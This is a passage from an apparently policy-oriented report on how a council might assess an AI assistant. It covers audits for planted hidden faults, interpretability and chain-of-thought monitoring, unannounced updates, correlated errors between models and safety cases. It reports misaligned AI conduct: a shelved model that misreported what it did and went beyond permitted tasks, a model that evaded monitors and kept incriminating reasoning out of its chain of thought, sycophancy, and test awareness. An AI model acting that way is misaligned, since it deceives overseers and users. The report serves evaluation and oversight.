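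We can use these rates to estimate what a clean audit is worth. Suppose that one assistant in ten has a hidden fault and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If an audit finds 58% of faults, the chance that an assistant with a clean report has one is

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

If the audit finds only 22.2%, the chance is about 8%, hardly better than the 10% before anyone looked.

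These detection rates may underestimate what a good professional audit would find, since the auditor was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one or a human team might do better. They may also overestimate it, because the auditor was allowed a generous ten guesses and, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely. The auditor also knew that there was something to find, whereas someone who audits a commercial product does not and has to decide when to stop looking.

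### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. Their methods could reveal a disposition that has not yet affected any answer. Kaplan, for example, measured the internal activity of Qwen3.5-9B along directions that other researchers had linked to particular traits. The readings moved steadily as the share of harmful advice in the model's training grew, even while its answers seemed unaffected.

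Interpretability tools have helped unevenly in audits. One of the behaviours in *AuditBench* was scepticism about AI regulation. On one of the easier models, the auditor found it in 1 of 16 attempts using ordinary conversation. The auditor found it in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable features, which pointed towards AI governance. But with each of two methods that needed no access to the model's internals, the auditor found it in 15 of 16. Across all the models, the best of those methods also beat every interpretability tool.

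Interpretability methods can also mislead. When Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activity to make them more honest, the auditor's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating these.

The method works best when researchers know what they are looking for. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models studied, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones by the model's internal activity. The researchers could train that classifier because they had labelled examples of both kinds, which nobody has for a disposition that nobody has thought of. The council faces a more basic obstacle because a customer who uses a model over the internet cannot see its internal activity.

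### Reading the stated reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the supplier makes these steps available, anyone can read them, unlike the model's internal activity. They can show misalignment that does not appear in the answer. Kaplan cites a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which 40–80% of a model's misaligned responses consisted of misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable final answer. But in his own experiment, Qwen's reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so reading it would not have exposed the change.

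The method depends on models continuing to write down what matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

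OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the detailed safety report on the model, in which the company's standard evaluations also show a decline, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes the report's description of it as a "substantial decrease". OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. The lower number of flags is encouraging, but if the monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, it could mean either that Astra misbehaves less or that its misbehaviour is harder to see.

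According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending one of its design features until nobody could read an AI's reasoning. OpenAI similarly thinks auditors need techniques that go beyond examining the chain of thought.

### A release that testing stopped

Tests with these limits can still catch serious faults. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

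Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at completing difficult tasks. A buyer who measured only how often it completed them would have preferred it to the older model. This is a good reason to test dispositions separately from performance, and OpenAI acted on the result even though it meant giving up a product launch.

The case is weaker evidence that such tests catch most faults. We hear about the models that fail, but a model that successfully hid the same tendencies would have passed and gone on sale. OpenAI also designed the tests, ran them and set the standard for passing. Its decision shows it was willing to act on this result, but outsiders can't tell how close the models it released came to failing.

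### Whether we can verify people any better

A supplier might object that nobody can verify a human clerk's disposition either. The council hires people after an interview and two references, and now and then one turns out to be dishonest. Proof of a good disposition therefore cannot be a condition for relying on anyone. But the council has other grounds for relying on its clerks, and some of them apply much less well to an AI.

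Of the ways to assess a clerk's reliability, checking the track record works best for an AI model. A popular model may answer more questions in a day than a clerk does in a career. An assessor can also test it on a thousand slightly different versions of the same letter, which would be impractical with a clerk. The main weakness is that a model's record, unlike a clerk's, may belong to a version no longer in use, because providers update models under unchanged names, as Kaplan notes.

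Our understanding of human motives is a poor guide to when an AI will go wrong. People have a good idea of what tempts other people. An honest clerk might take a bribe when he is in debt, or lose the file of a neighbour he hates, so councils have rules about gifts and conflicts of interest. But nobody would have guessed that a model might behave maliciously at the mention of a fishing trip. If we cannot list the situations in which an AI is likely to go wrong, we do not know where to put the safeguards.

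Sanctions affect an AI model only indirectly. Fear of dismissal or prison can restrain a clerk with poor motives, just as fear of the law restrained the sexist employer in Potter's example. The council can fine or sue its supplier, which gives the supplier a reason to test more carefully, but it does not restrain the model when a trigger appears. Training resembles a sanction in that it discourages bad behaviour, but its effect may not extend as far. Fear of prison also restrains people in situations they have never met before, while the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained to behave well still misbehaved in situations the training had not covered.

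So the comparison supports treating the assistant like a new clerk, whom the council would not allow to approve large payments in their first week, rather than like a colleague of twenty years.

### What the council can ask for

A council is a small customer, but it can put these requests in its tender:

- The results of probes for sycophancy, political slant and deception, with the number of tests, the difference between two runs of the unchanged model, and the settings, which should be the ones that the council will use.
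- How often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested, and how the supplier measured this.
- A report by an outside auditor, with the share of planted faults that the same auditor finds in practice models.
- A description of who trained the model and who adapted it for the council, including what kind of data they used and who could have tampered with it.
- Permission to send test letters through the live service at any time, without telling the supplier which ones they are.

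A good supplier may present much of this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The last request may be the most valuable, because it lets the council gather evidence that the supplier did not select.

No supplier can yet show that its model has no hidden dispositions, only that certain people looked for certain faults, by certain methods, and did not find them. If a supplier promises more than this in its bid, the assessor should ask which planted faults its tests have missed, and be wary if the supplier answers "none".

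The council can also rely less on the question by adding a separate box for illness and disability to the online form. The official would then learn about the wheelchair even if the assistant had a fault that nobody has found.

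## Checking how much depends on one provider

Suppose the council's assistant has passed every test so far. Those tests covered one copy of the system over a few months, and they leave out two risks that are much smaller with clerks. The company that owns the underlying model can change it for all its customers at once, and everyone who uses the model is exposed to the same mistakes.

The council may not deal directly with the model's owner. Its supplier might rent a model from a larger company, add its own instructions and connect it to the council's web pages, so three organisations could each change what residents read. The assessor has to find out what each organisation can do to the system, whether or not trusting a machine means trusting its makers, as some philosophers think.

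### What users cannot know after an update

Officials who use the assistant every day will learn what it does well and badly. They might find that it summarises housing letters well but gets dates wrong, and read its summaries with that in mind. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that this knowledge applies to the version people learned it from. After an update, the assistant may summarise the same letter differently, and an official who cannot find out why no longer knows which of her precautions still make sense. Hatherley calls this problem update opacity.

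An official might not know what changed for one of three reasons. Nobody may have recorded it. The supplier may have a record but keep it in technical files that she never sees. Or she may have the record but be unable to use it, because it runs to thirty pages and she has two minutes to read it.

Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a system that advises hospitals on stroke patients. After an upgrade to the hospitals' scanners, the provider retrains the system on recent cases. Its overall accuracy rises slightly, and it still complies with the EU's AI Act. But it now recommends transferring some elderly patients to a specialist centre more often, and its advice on borderline cases flips more often. Four days later, a doctor who has heard nothing about the update decides to monitor a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system complied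 with the rules, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

If providers announced every change, users would soon stop reading the announcements. If they announced none, more doctors would end up in the same position. If they stopped updating, their systems would gradually stop fitting the conditions in which people use them. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold instead. The provider measures the system in several respects when it goes into service, measures it again after each update, and tells users if the total difference exceeds a limit, ε. In its simplest form the rule is

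|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … > ε,

where each b is an original measurement and each a is the new one. In an invented example, the council's assistant goes from 95% to 97% accuracy on recycling and from 99% to 97% on appeals. Its average is still 97%, so a supplier that looked only at the average would see no change. The sum is 4 points, which would trigger a notice if the limit were 3. Because the rule always compares the system with the original version, it also catches small changes that add up over several updates.

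The rule depends on what the provider measures. In the stroke example, it would trigger nothing unless somebody tracked elderly patients separately. It can also miss a change in which errors the system makes. If a system gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong before an update and a different 50 wrong afterwards, its accuracy is the same, but 100 answers have switched between right and wrong. Officials who had learned where to expect errors would now look for them in the wrong places. The council should therefore ask to see the questions whose answers changed as well as the scores.

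Ferrario and Hatherley also want the notice to suit its reader. The doctor would see one line saying which patients the change affects, on the screen where she makes decisions. Managers would get a summary, auditors would get a full record, and the hospital would confirm that it had received the notice. This seems sensible, but suppliers have reason to prefer few notices, so the council should have a say in setting the limit.

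### A change that nobody approved

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to people on the social network X. Like other chatbots, it has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation. xAI says somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to this prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (404 Media, 2025) quotes the company's statement, which says the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated xAI's policies.

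Users noticed the response because it appeared in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes someone asking Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary and getting a reply about "white genocide" in South Africa. The replies stopped within a few hours, and somebody deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before giving an explanation.

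The edit was easy to notice because it affected answers about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, readers might have taken the answers for Grok's ordinary output. An earlier change was more targeted. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in February 2025 Grok briefly suppressed sources that discussed Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders blamed an employee who had made an unapproved change to the prompt.

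Whoever made the edit in May bypassed xAI's review process. The company then promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and, as IT-Online reports, began publishing the system prompts so that the public could review every change. But in July the chatbot started calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI then removed a directive, and quotes a data ethics teacher who thought that changes to Grok had encouraged the toxic replies. Publishing prompts helps outsiders work out what went wrong, but a company can still write a bad prompt.

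### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's case is different because the company tested and approved the change before releasing it. On 24 April 2025 it began sending out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward in training, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

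The standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

Many other users soon complained of excessive flattery (VentureBeat, 2025), and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some people therefore had the flattering version for up to five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

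OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. If the council's assistant had run on this version, the council might not have known that the assistant had become more likely to say yes when a resident asked, "I've got 28 days to appeal, haven't I?" A stricter approval process might have stopped the edit to Grok's prompt, but the GPT-4o update had been through one.

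The council therefore needs its own test, and the best one uses the same questions before and after an update. Suppose the assessor asks 300 questions each time, and 12 answers go from right to wrong while 3 go from wrong to right. If the update had made no difference overall, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only about 3.5% of the time. If the assessor asked 300 new questions after the update instead, the same fall of 3 percentage points could much more easily be chance. As with Kaplan's probes, the assessor also needs to repeat the test without an update for comparison.

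### Slant from the owner and slant from the sources

Owners can also influence answers without any sudden change. Mehmeti (2026), in *When chatbots become ‘answer engines’*, describes a 2025 study, *The Chatbot Version of Truth*. The researchers asked ChatGPT (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Alice (Russia) 100 questions about Kosovo, the Western Balkans and disputed territories such as Crimea. They started a new chat for each question so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.

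Most of the answers were broadly accurate. ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the most accurate and often gave similarly worded answers. Alice most often refused to answer, avoided the subject or gave an ideologically slanted reply, particularly on politically sensitive topics. When the team asked three of the questions in English from six Balkan countries, Alice replied in Russian in some and refused to answer in others. Someone who tests a system from one office may therefore not see what users elsewhere get.

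Country of origin was a poor guide here, since the Chinese chatbot did about as well as the American one. The subject may matter more. The Geopost's *Chinese artificial intelligence models spread propaganda globally* (2026) reports a warning from Estonia's foreign intelligence service that DeepSeek hides key information and inserts Chinese propaganda when the subject is Estonian security. An intelligence service is not a neutral judge, but a system could be accurate about Kosovo and slanted about Estonia. The language of the question can matter too. Euronews (2026) describes Policy Genome's test of six chatbots, in which the language affected how likely they were to repeat disinformation about the war in Ukraine, though the test used only seven questions.

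The sources a system draws on can also slant its answers, whoever owns the system. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few legitimate sources. Earlier research suggests that hostile states may be trying to influence chatbots by targeting these gaps. If they succeed, a French chatbot and an American one could repeat the same planted story.

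Few residents will ask the council about Crimea, so the assessor should look for slant on subjects where the model's owner or the supplier has something to gain, such as whether a resident should complain about the council's software.

### Why a second model is a weak check

A resident who doubts the assistant might ask another chatbot the same question, and a supplier might offer a second model as an automatic check. These checks help less the more often both systems get the same questions wrong.

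Suppose that each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of questions. Now suppose that the second is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is. Both are then wrong on 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% of questions, which is twelve times as often. Here is what that means for 10,000 questions (all of these figures are invented):

| Result | Independent errors | Linked errors |
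|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,300 |
| One right, one wrong | 950 | 400 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 300 |

If only two answers are possible, such as yes and no, two systems that are both wrong will agree. The answers they agree on are right 99.7% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 96.9% of the time if their errors are linked. The official in the earlier example could stop checking once accuracy passed 98.9%, so agreement between the systems would be enough for her only if their errors were independent.

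Disagreement between the two systems is more useful than agreement. In both columns, the first system is wrong in half the cases where they disagree, so those answers are well worth looking up. But when errors are linked, the systems disagree on only 200 of the first system's 500 mistakes, compared with 475 when errors are independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one collection, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Their wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance. In a second collection of 349 models, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. The 60% in the first collection is different from the invented 60% above, which is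 the chance that the second model is wrong at all. Both matter because a mistake escapes the check only if the second model is also wrong and gives the same answer.

Buying the second model from another company may not help much. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A council that bought the two most accurate models it could find might get two that make much the same errors.

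Shared mistakes also affect tests in which one AI marks another's answers. A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. So a supplier's score may be too high if an AI did the marking.

Newer studies suggest that adding more models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the models' errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 would be right about 98% of the time even if each model were right only 75% of the time.

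*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates, and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. The correction used earlier for repeated test questions applies here too:

30 / (1 + 29 × 0.59) ≈ 1.7.

Thirty such estimates are therefore worth fewer than two independent ones. Even on the one of the study's four data sets where the correlation was only 0.37, thirty estimates were worth about 2.6 independent ones. Larger models might do better or worse, but Kim and colleagues' findings give little reason to expect better.

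Some evidence favours using a second model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Song also had to discard one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the program that saved them, and could not verify the other records of Claude's reviews.

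A second model may still be worth consulting if it is cheap. It should not see the first answer, because language models, especially small ones, tend to conform to answers they are shown, according to research summarised in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). Even when they answer separately, two systems that read the same outdated council page will probably give the same outdated deadline. A housing officer who compares the answer with the current rule would catch that mistake.

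### One mistake for everyone, and one correction

Shared errors also concentrate harm. If 1,000 tenants a year ask about the appeal deadline and each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about ten tenants a year will get the wrong date, and hardly ever more than twenty. If there is instead a 1% chance each year that the assistant gives everyone the wrong date, nobody will be misled in most years, but all 1,000 tenants will be in about one year in 100. The average is ten a year in both cases, but a council that could help ten tenants reopen their cases might be unable to help a thousand.

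People can also lose the second chance they would get from someone who makes different mistakes. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms' rankings were unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would be rejected by every firm. When each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% were rejected by every firm. Some of them were surely weak candidates, so not all of these rejections were errors. But when one model misjudges a good candidate, the next firm is less likely to judge her differently. The same could happen to a family with an unusual letter if the council, the housing charity and the landlord all use similar models to summarise it.

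The best argument for a common system is that it can spread corrections as quickly as mistakes. Grok's strange replies stopped within hours, and OpenAI restored the earlier version of ChatGPT in about a day. A council would probably need weeks to retrain all its clerks, and its old leaflets might stay in waiting rooms for years.

This advantage depends on somebody noticing the mistake. Suppose the assistant gives 20 tenants a day a wrong deadline and nobody notices for 30 days. It would mislead 600 tenants, and correcting the mistake within an hour instead of a day would spare at most another 20. If one of ten clerks had the wrong date and took a tenth of the calls, she would mislead 60 tenants in that time. The council would have to notice the assistant's mistake within three days to keep the number that low. It might well do so, since ten times as many people could complain.

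A correction also comes too late for people who have already acted on a wrong answer. The council should therefore keep a record of the answers it gives, and could let residents leave an email address so it can tell them if an answer turns out to be wrong. Deleting the bad answers, as somebody did with Grok's, would make it harder for a tenant to prove what she was told. Correcting a fact on a website also doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will pick up the correction, as Full Fact's experience suggests.

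### If the other channels disappear

People often discover mistakes by comparing sources. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues that AI makes such comparisons rarer. A traditional search returns a list of pages that may disagree, whereas a chatbot combines them into one answer. Debate also moves from public places into private chats. Bailey expects this to weaken people's collective ability to correct mistakes, and she wants public reports on how often these systems are wrong and how quickly companies correct the errors. Her essay is more a prediction than a finding, but figures on correction speed would be useful to any buyer.

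AI systems also depend on the sources they compete with. ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator, notes that AI summaries appear above the traditional links in search results, which affects how visible those links are. If fewer people visit news sites, some may lose so much income that they close, leaving later AI systems with fewer human reports to draw on. For some towns and subjects, this could create the data voids that Maristany de las Casas describes.

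Each step is plausible, but there is little evidence yet for the whole chain. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that a small but growing share of the public gets news directly from chatbots. Local newspapers were also closing long before chatbots existed.

The council could cause a similar loss on a smaller scale. A housing officer keeps its web page about appeals accurate and up to date, and she often learns that a sentence is confusing when a tenant phones to ask about it. If the assistant takes over most of the calls, the council may be tempted to close the phone line and later cut the officer's job. The assistant would then draw on a page that nobody maintains. The council would also lose the phone log, which supplied the questions for its accuracy test. It should count these benefits when it works out what the phone line is worth.

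Officials could also lose the ability to work without summaries. Suppose reading a full letter takes six minutes and reading its summary takes one. For 500 letters a week, that is 50 hours of work compared with about 8. If the service failed for a week, the council would need about 42 extra hours of staff time, which it could probably find now but might not after reducing its staff. To prepare, officials could work from the full letters for one week a year. This would keep them in practice, and they could then compare the letters with the summaries to see what the assistant had left out.

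### Questions for the supplier

The assessor can put these questions to the supplier before the council signs anything:

| Question | What a useful answer includes |
|---|---|
| Which model does the assistant use, and who can change its output? | The exact version, its owner, and every company that can edit its instructions, sources or settings |
| Who can edit the system prompt? | A second person who must approve each edit, a dated record, and a copy for the council |
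| Can the council stay on a version it has tested? | How long that version will remain available, and how quickly the supplier can restore it after a bad update |
| Which changes will the supplier announce? | An agreed limit for each task, the date of the change, and the questions whose answers changed |
| Who receives the announcement? | A named person at the council who confirms receipt, and a one-line version for officials' screens |
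| Does another AI check or mark the answers? | Which model it is, whether it sees the first answer, and how many planted errors it missed |
| What happens after a wrong answer? | How long a correction takes, and how the council can find out who received the wrong answer |
| What happens if the service stops? | How the council gets back its letters, logs and corrections, and how long a move to another supplier would take |

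A supplier that rents its model may be unable to answer some of these questions. For example, it cannot promise to warn the council about an update that the model's owner does not announce. An honest supplier will admit this, and the council can then ask whether the owner offers a fixed version, or choose a supplier that controls more of its system. If neither is possible, the council should repeat its 300 questions on its own schedule, whether or not it has been told of a change.

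## Deciding how far to rely, on what conditions, and who verifies them

The council's assessor now has test results for accuracy and fidelity, records of how officials and residents behave, some probes for hidden dispositions, and the supplier's answers about updates. Combining all this into one score would discard most of what the council needs for a decision.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose a bidder scores 98 out of 100 for accuracy, 96 for fidelity, 90 for how well people rely on its assistant, and 40 for control over updates, because the model's owner can change the model without telling anyone. (All figures about the council are invented.) The average is 81, so a rival with 81 for everything would look equally good. But after one unannounced update, the 98 and the 96 might no longer apply, because residents would be using a different version from the one that was scored.

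Missing evidence is even harder to average. If nobody has tested the assistant's dispositions, leaving that mark out of the average has the same effect as assuming it would be 81. A supplier would therefore gain by skipping any test it expected to do badly on.

Some researchers want an overall measure. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, start from the seven requirements of the European Commission's expert group, treat them and their components as linked points in a network, and apply PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. They hope to make assessments less subjective than organisations' self-assessments. Such a score might help someone compare many systems quickly, but a council choosing one system needs to know what faults the system has and whether the council can work around them.

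It helps to ask what must be true for a particular use to be acceptable. For residents to act on the assistant's answers about recycling without checking them, the answers must be accurate enough, the system must not have changed since the assessor tested it, mistakes must do little harm, and somebody must notice if mistakes become common. If the council is 90% sure of each of these conditions, and they are independent, it can be only about 66% sure of all four (0.9⁴). Even complete certainty about accuracy would raise this to just 73%, so the assessor should stop testing accuracy and work on the other three conditions.

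When evidence for one of these is missing, the council can sometimes change how it uses the system so that the gap matters less, as with the separate box for illness and disability on its online form.

### Safety cases

Engineers set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They are already common in aviation and nuclear power, as Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. The author states a claim, divides it into parts that would together establish it, and gives the evidence for each part. Here is a short one for the claim that residents can use the assistant's answers about recycling days unchecked:

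| What has to be true | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of answers are right | 6 errors in 300 test questions, so an error rate of at most about 4% | Residents may ask about things the test left out |
| The system is the one that was tested | A contract that requires notice of updates, and a weekly test | The model's owner may not tell the supplier about a change |
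| A wrong answer does little harm | A bin stays full for another week | A missed collection of medical waste would be worse |
| Somebody notices if errors become common | A log of answers, and residents' complaints | People may not bother to complain about bins |

The last column matters because an argument is defensible only if someone has tried to attack it. Here the column shows that the council should exclude medical waste from the claim.

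OpenAI has recently applied the idea to training. It published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, the day it announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because it cannot yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear plants.

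Much of the procedure is meant to produce disagreement. According to Bu's report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the run. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must activate its plan for pausing every affected run.

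The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines are a good list to aim for but worries about relying on a list of risks. That worry seems justified, since a list can't include risks that nobody has thought of.

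A safety case for communication would need a different claim. OpenAI has to argue that a model will not do damage during training, whereas the council has to argue, for example, that an official who reads only the summary learns every fact that should affect her decision. Some of the evidence would also have to come from senders, because an unfaithful summary, unlike an aircraft crash, can go unnoticed. A father may never learn why the council offered his family a flat up three flights of stairs, so the council cannot count a lack of complaints as evidence that its summaries are faithful. The council can copy OpenAI's dissent more or less directly by asking a housing officer who had no part in choosing the supplier to write one.

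A veto achieves little if the people who hold it approve things they don't understand. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that rubber-stamping can satisfy any oversight that checks only whether someone approved. He proposes that every important choice should come with a condition that would have reversed it, stated so that a third party can test it. His example of what happens without this is felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges' use of discretion differed by race among defendants with the same risk score. The judges didn't have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so the pattern emerged only in a later statistical study. Lumbroso accepts that people can invent a condition to look good, but testing it can expose them.

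### Four possible verdicts

The council can reach a different verdict for each use of the assistant.

| Verdict | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Do not use | None, because this applies until someone makes a case for the use |
| Use with every output checked | The check catches most errors, people carry it out, and the job still costs less than it would without the assistant |
| Use unchecked within stated limits | Tests on that task show that checking is no longer worthwhile, other tasks can be kept out, and somebody will notice a change |
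| Use by default | All of this for anything people may ask, including rare cases, with evidence about dispositions and a working alternative if the system fails |

"Unchecked" means the user does not check, though the council should still check a sample. The required accuracy comes from the thresholds worked out earlier.

If someone compares every output with its source, the council needs less evidence about hidden dispositions, since the comparison can expose deliberate omissions as well as accidental ones. But this can take more time than the assistant saves. An official who checks every summary against its letter spends seven minutes on each case, compared with six without the assistant. For 500 letters a week, that is about 58 hours instead of 50. Checking every summary would therefore make sense only if the summaries helped officials notice things they would otherwise miss.

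By contrast, a check on an appeal deadline takes a minute and could save a tenancy.

The last verdict would make the assistant part of the council's infrastructure. No supplier could meet the standard for that verdict today for a service that someone's home may depend on, because nobody can yet rule out rare faults in a system that takes questions on any subject.

### Conditions of use

A verdict other than "do not use" depends on conditions, and each one guards against a different failure.

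| Condition | What it guards against | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| The sender confirms the summary | Lost or altered meaning | People approve distorted text unless they are asked about specific facts |
| Answers link to their sources | Errors that a user could catch | Many people never open the link |
| The system shows when it is unsure | Users acting on fragile answers as if they were secure | The warnings can become less accurate after an update |
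| The supplier gives notice of updates | Officials relying on what they learned about an older version | The supplier may not know about the owner's changes |
| The council keeps a human channel open | Residents having to use a system they distrust | Closing it would save money |
| The assessor repeats the tests | Changes that nobody announced | Rare triggers will probably not come up |
| The council states its grounds for withdrawal | Staff getting used to a system that is slowly getting worse | Vague grounds are easy to argue away |

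The interval between tests limits how many people a new fault can harm. If 20 tenants a day ask about an appeal deadline, and the assistant starts giving the wrong one just after a weekly test, it could mislead 140 of them before the next test. A daily test would reduce that to 20, if it covers that deadline.

The council should set numerical grounds for withdrawal before it becomes attached to the system. For recycling, the assessor could mark a random sample of 100 answers each week and suspend the service if 10 or more are wrong. With a true error rate of 4%, this would happen by chance in about 0.7% of weeks, or roughly once in three years. If an update raised the error rate to 15%, the assessor would suspend the service in the first week about 94% of the time. The council could choose a stricter limit, but the assessor would then suspend a good service more often.

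### Practitioners who trust the checks

Some software engineers already work in a similar way. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), in fields that included telecoms, defence, banking and government. One of them, at a global software-services firm, described generative AI as "a genius junior engineer" whose work needs constant validation. The researchers also cite security work in which designers treat the model as untrusted and put the safeguards in the system around it.

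Bosch and colleagues use the interviews to derive four ways in which organisations establish trust, which they call operational, engineering, statistical and containment-based. They suggest that an organisation should match the authority it gives an AI to the assurance, oversight and other safeguards it has. Too much authority creates risk, and safeguards that do not fit the task create needless friction. On this view, a council that checked every recycling answer would also be making a mistake, though a much less serious one than leaving appeal deadlines unchecked.

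The idea is plausible, but Bosch and colleagues present it as a hypothesis for others to test. They recruited the 18 people partly through their own professional networks and did not aim for a representative sample. Software is also easier to check than most messages. An engineer can run a program to see whether it works, but no similar test exists for a summary of a father's letter. Even in software, checking is becoming a bottleneck, according to research Bosch and colleagues cite in which AI produced code faster than people could review it.

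### What outside auditors verify

The council also has to decide whose checks to believe. Full Fact argues that AI companies should not mark their own tests, and reports that the head of Microsoft AI has told the BBC much the same. He wants independent auditors who have access to companies' systems but are not embedded in the companies. The argument is persuasive because a company that writes, runs and marks its own test has many chances to be lenient without lying. Full Fact's own project provides some of this outside scrutiny. It publishes its questions and reference answers, so anyone can dispute a mark, but companies can also prepare for any question it reuses.

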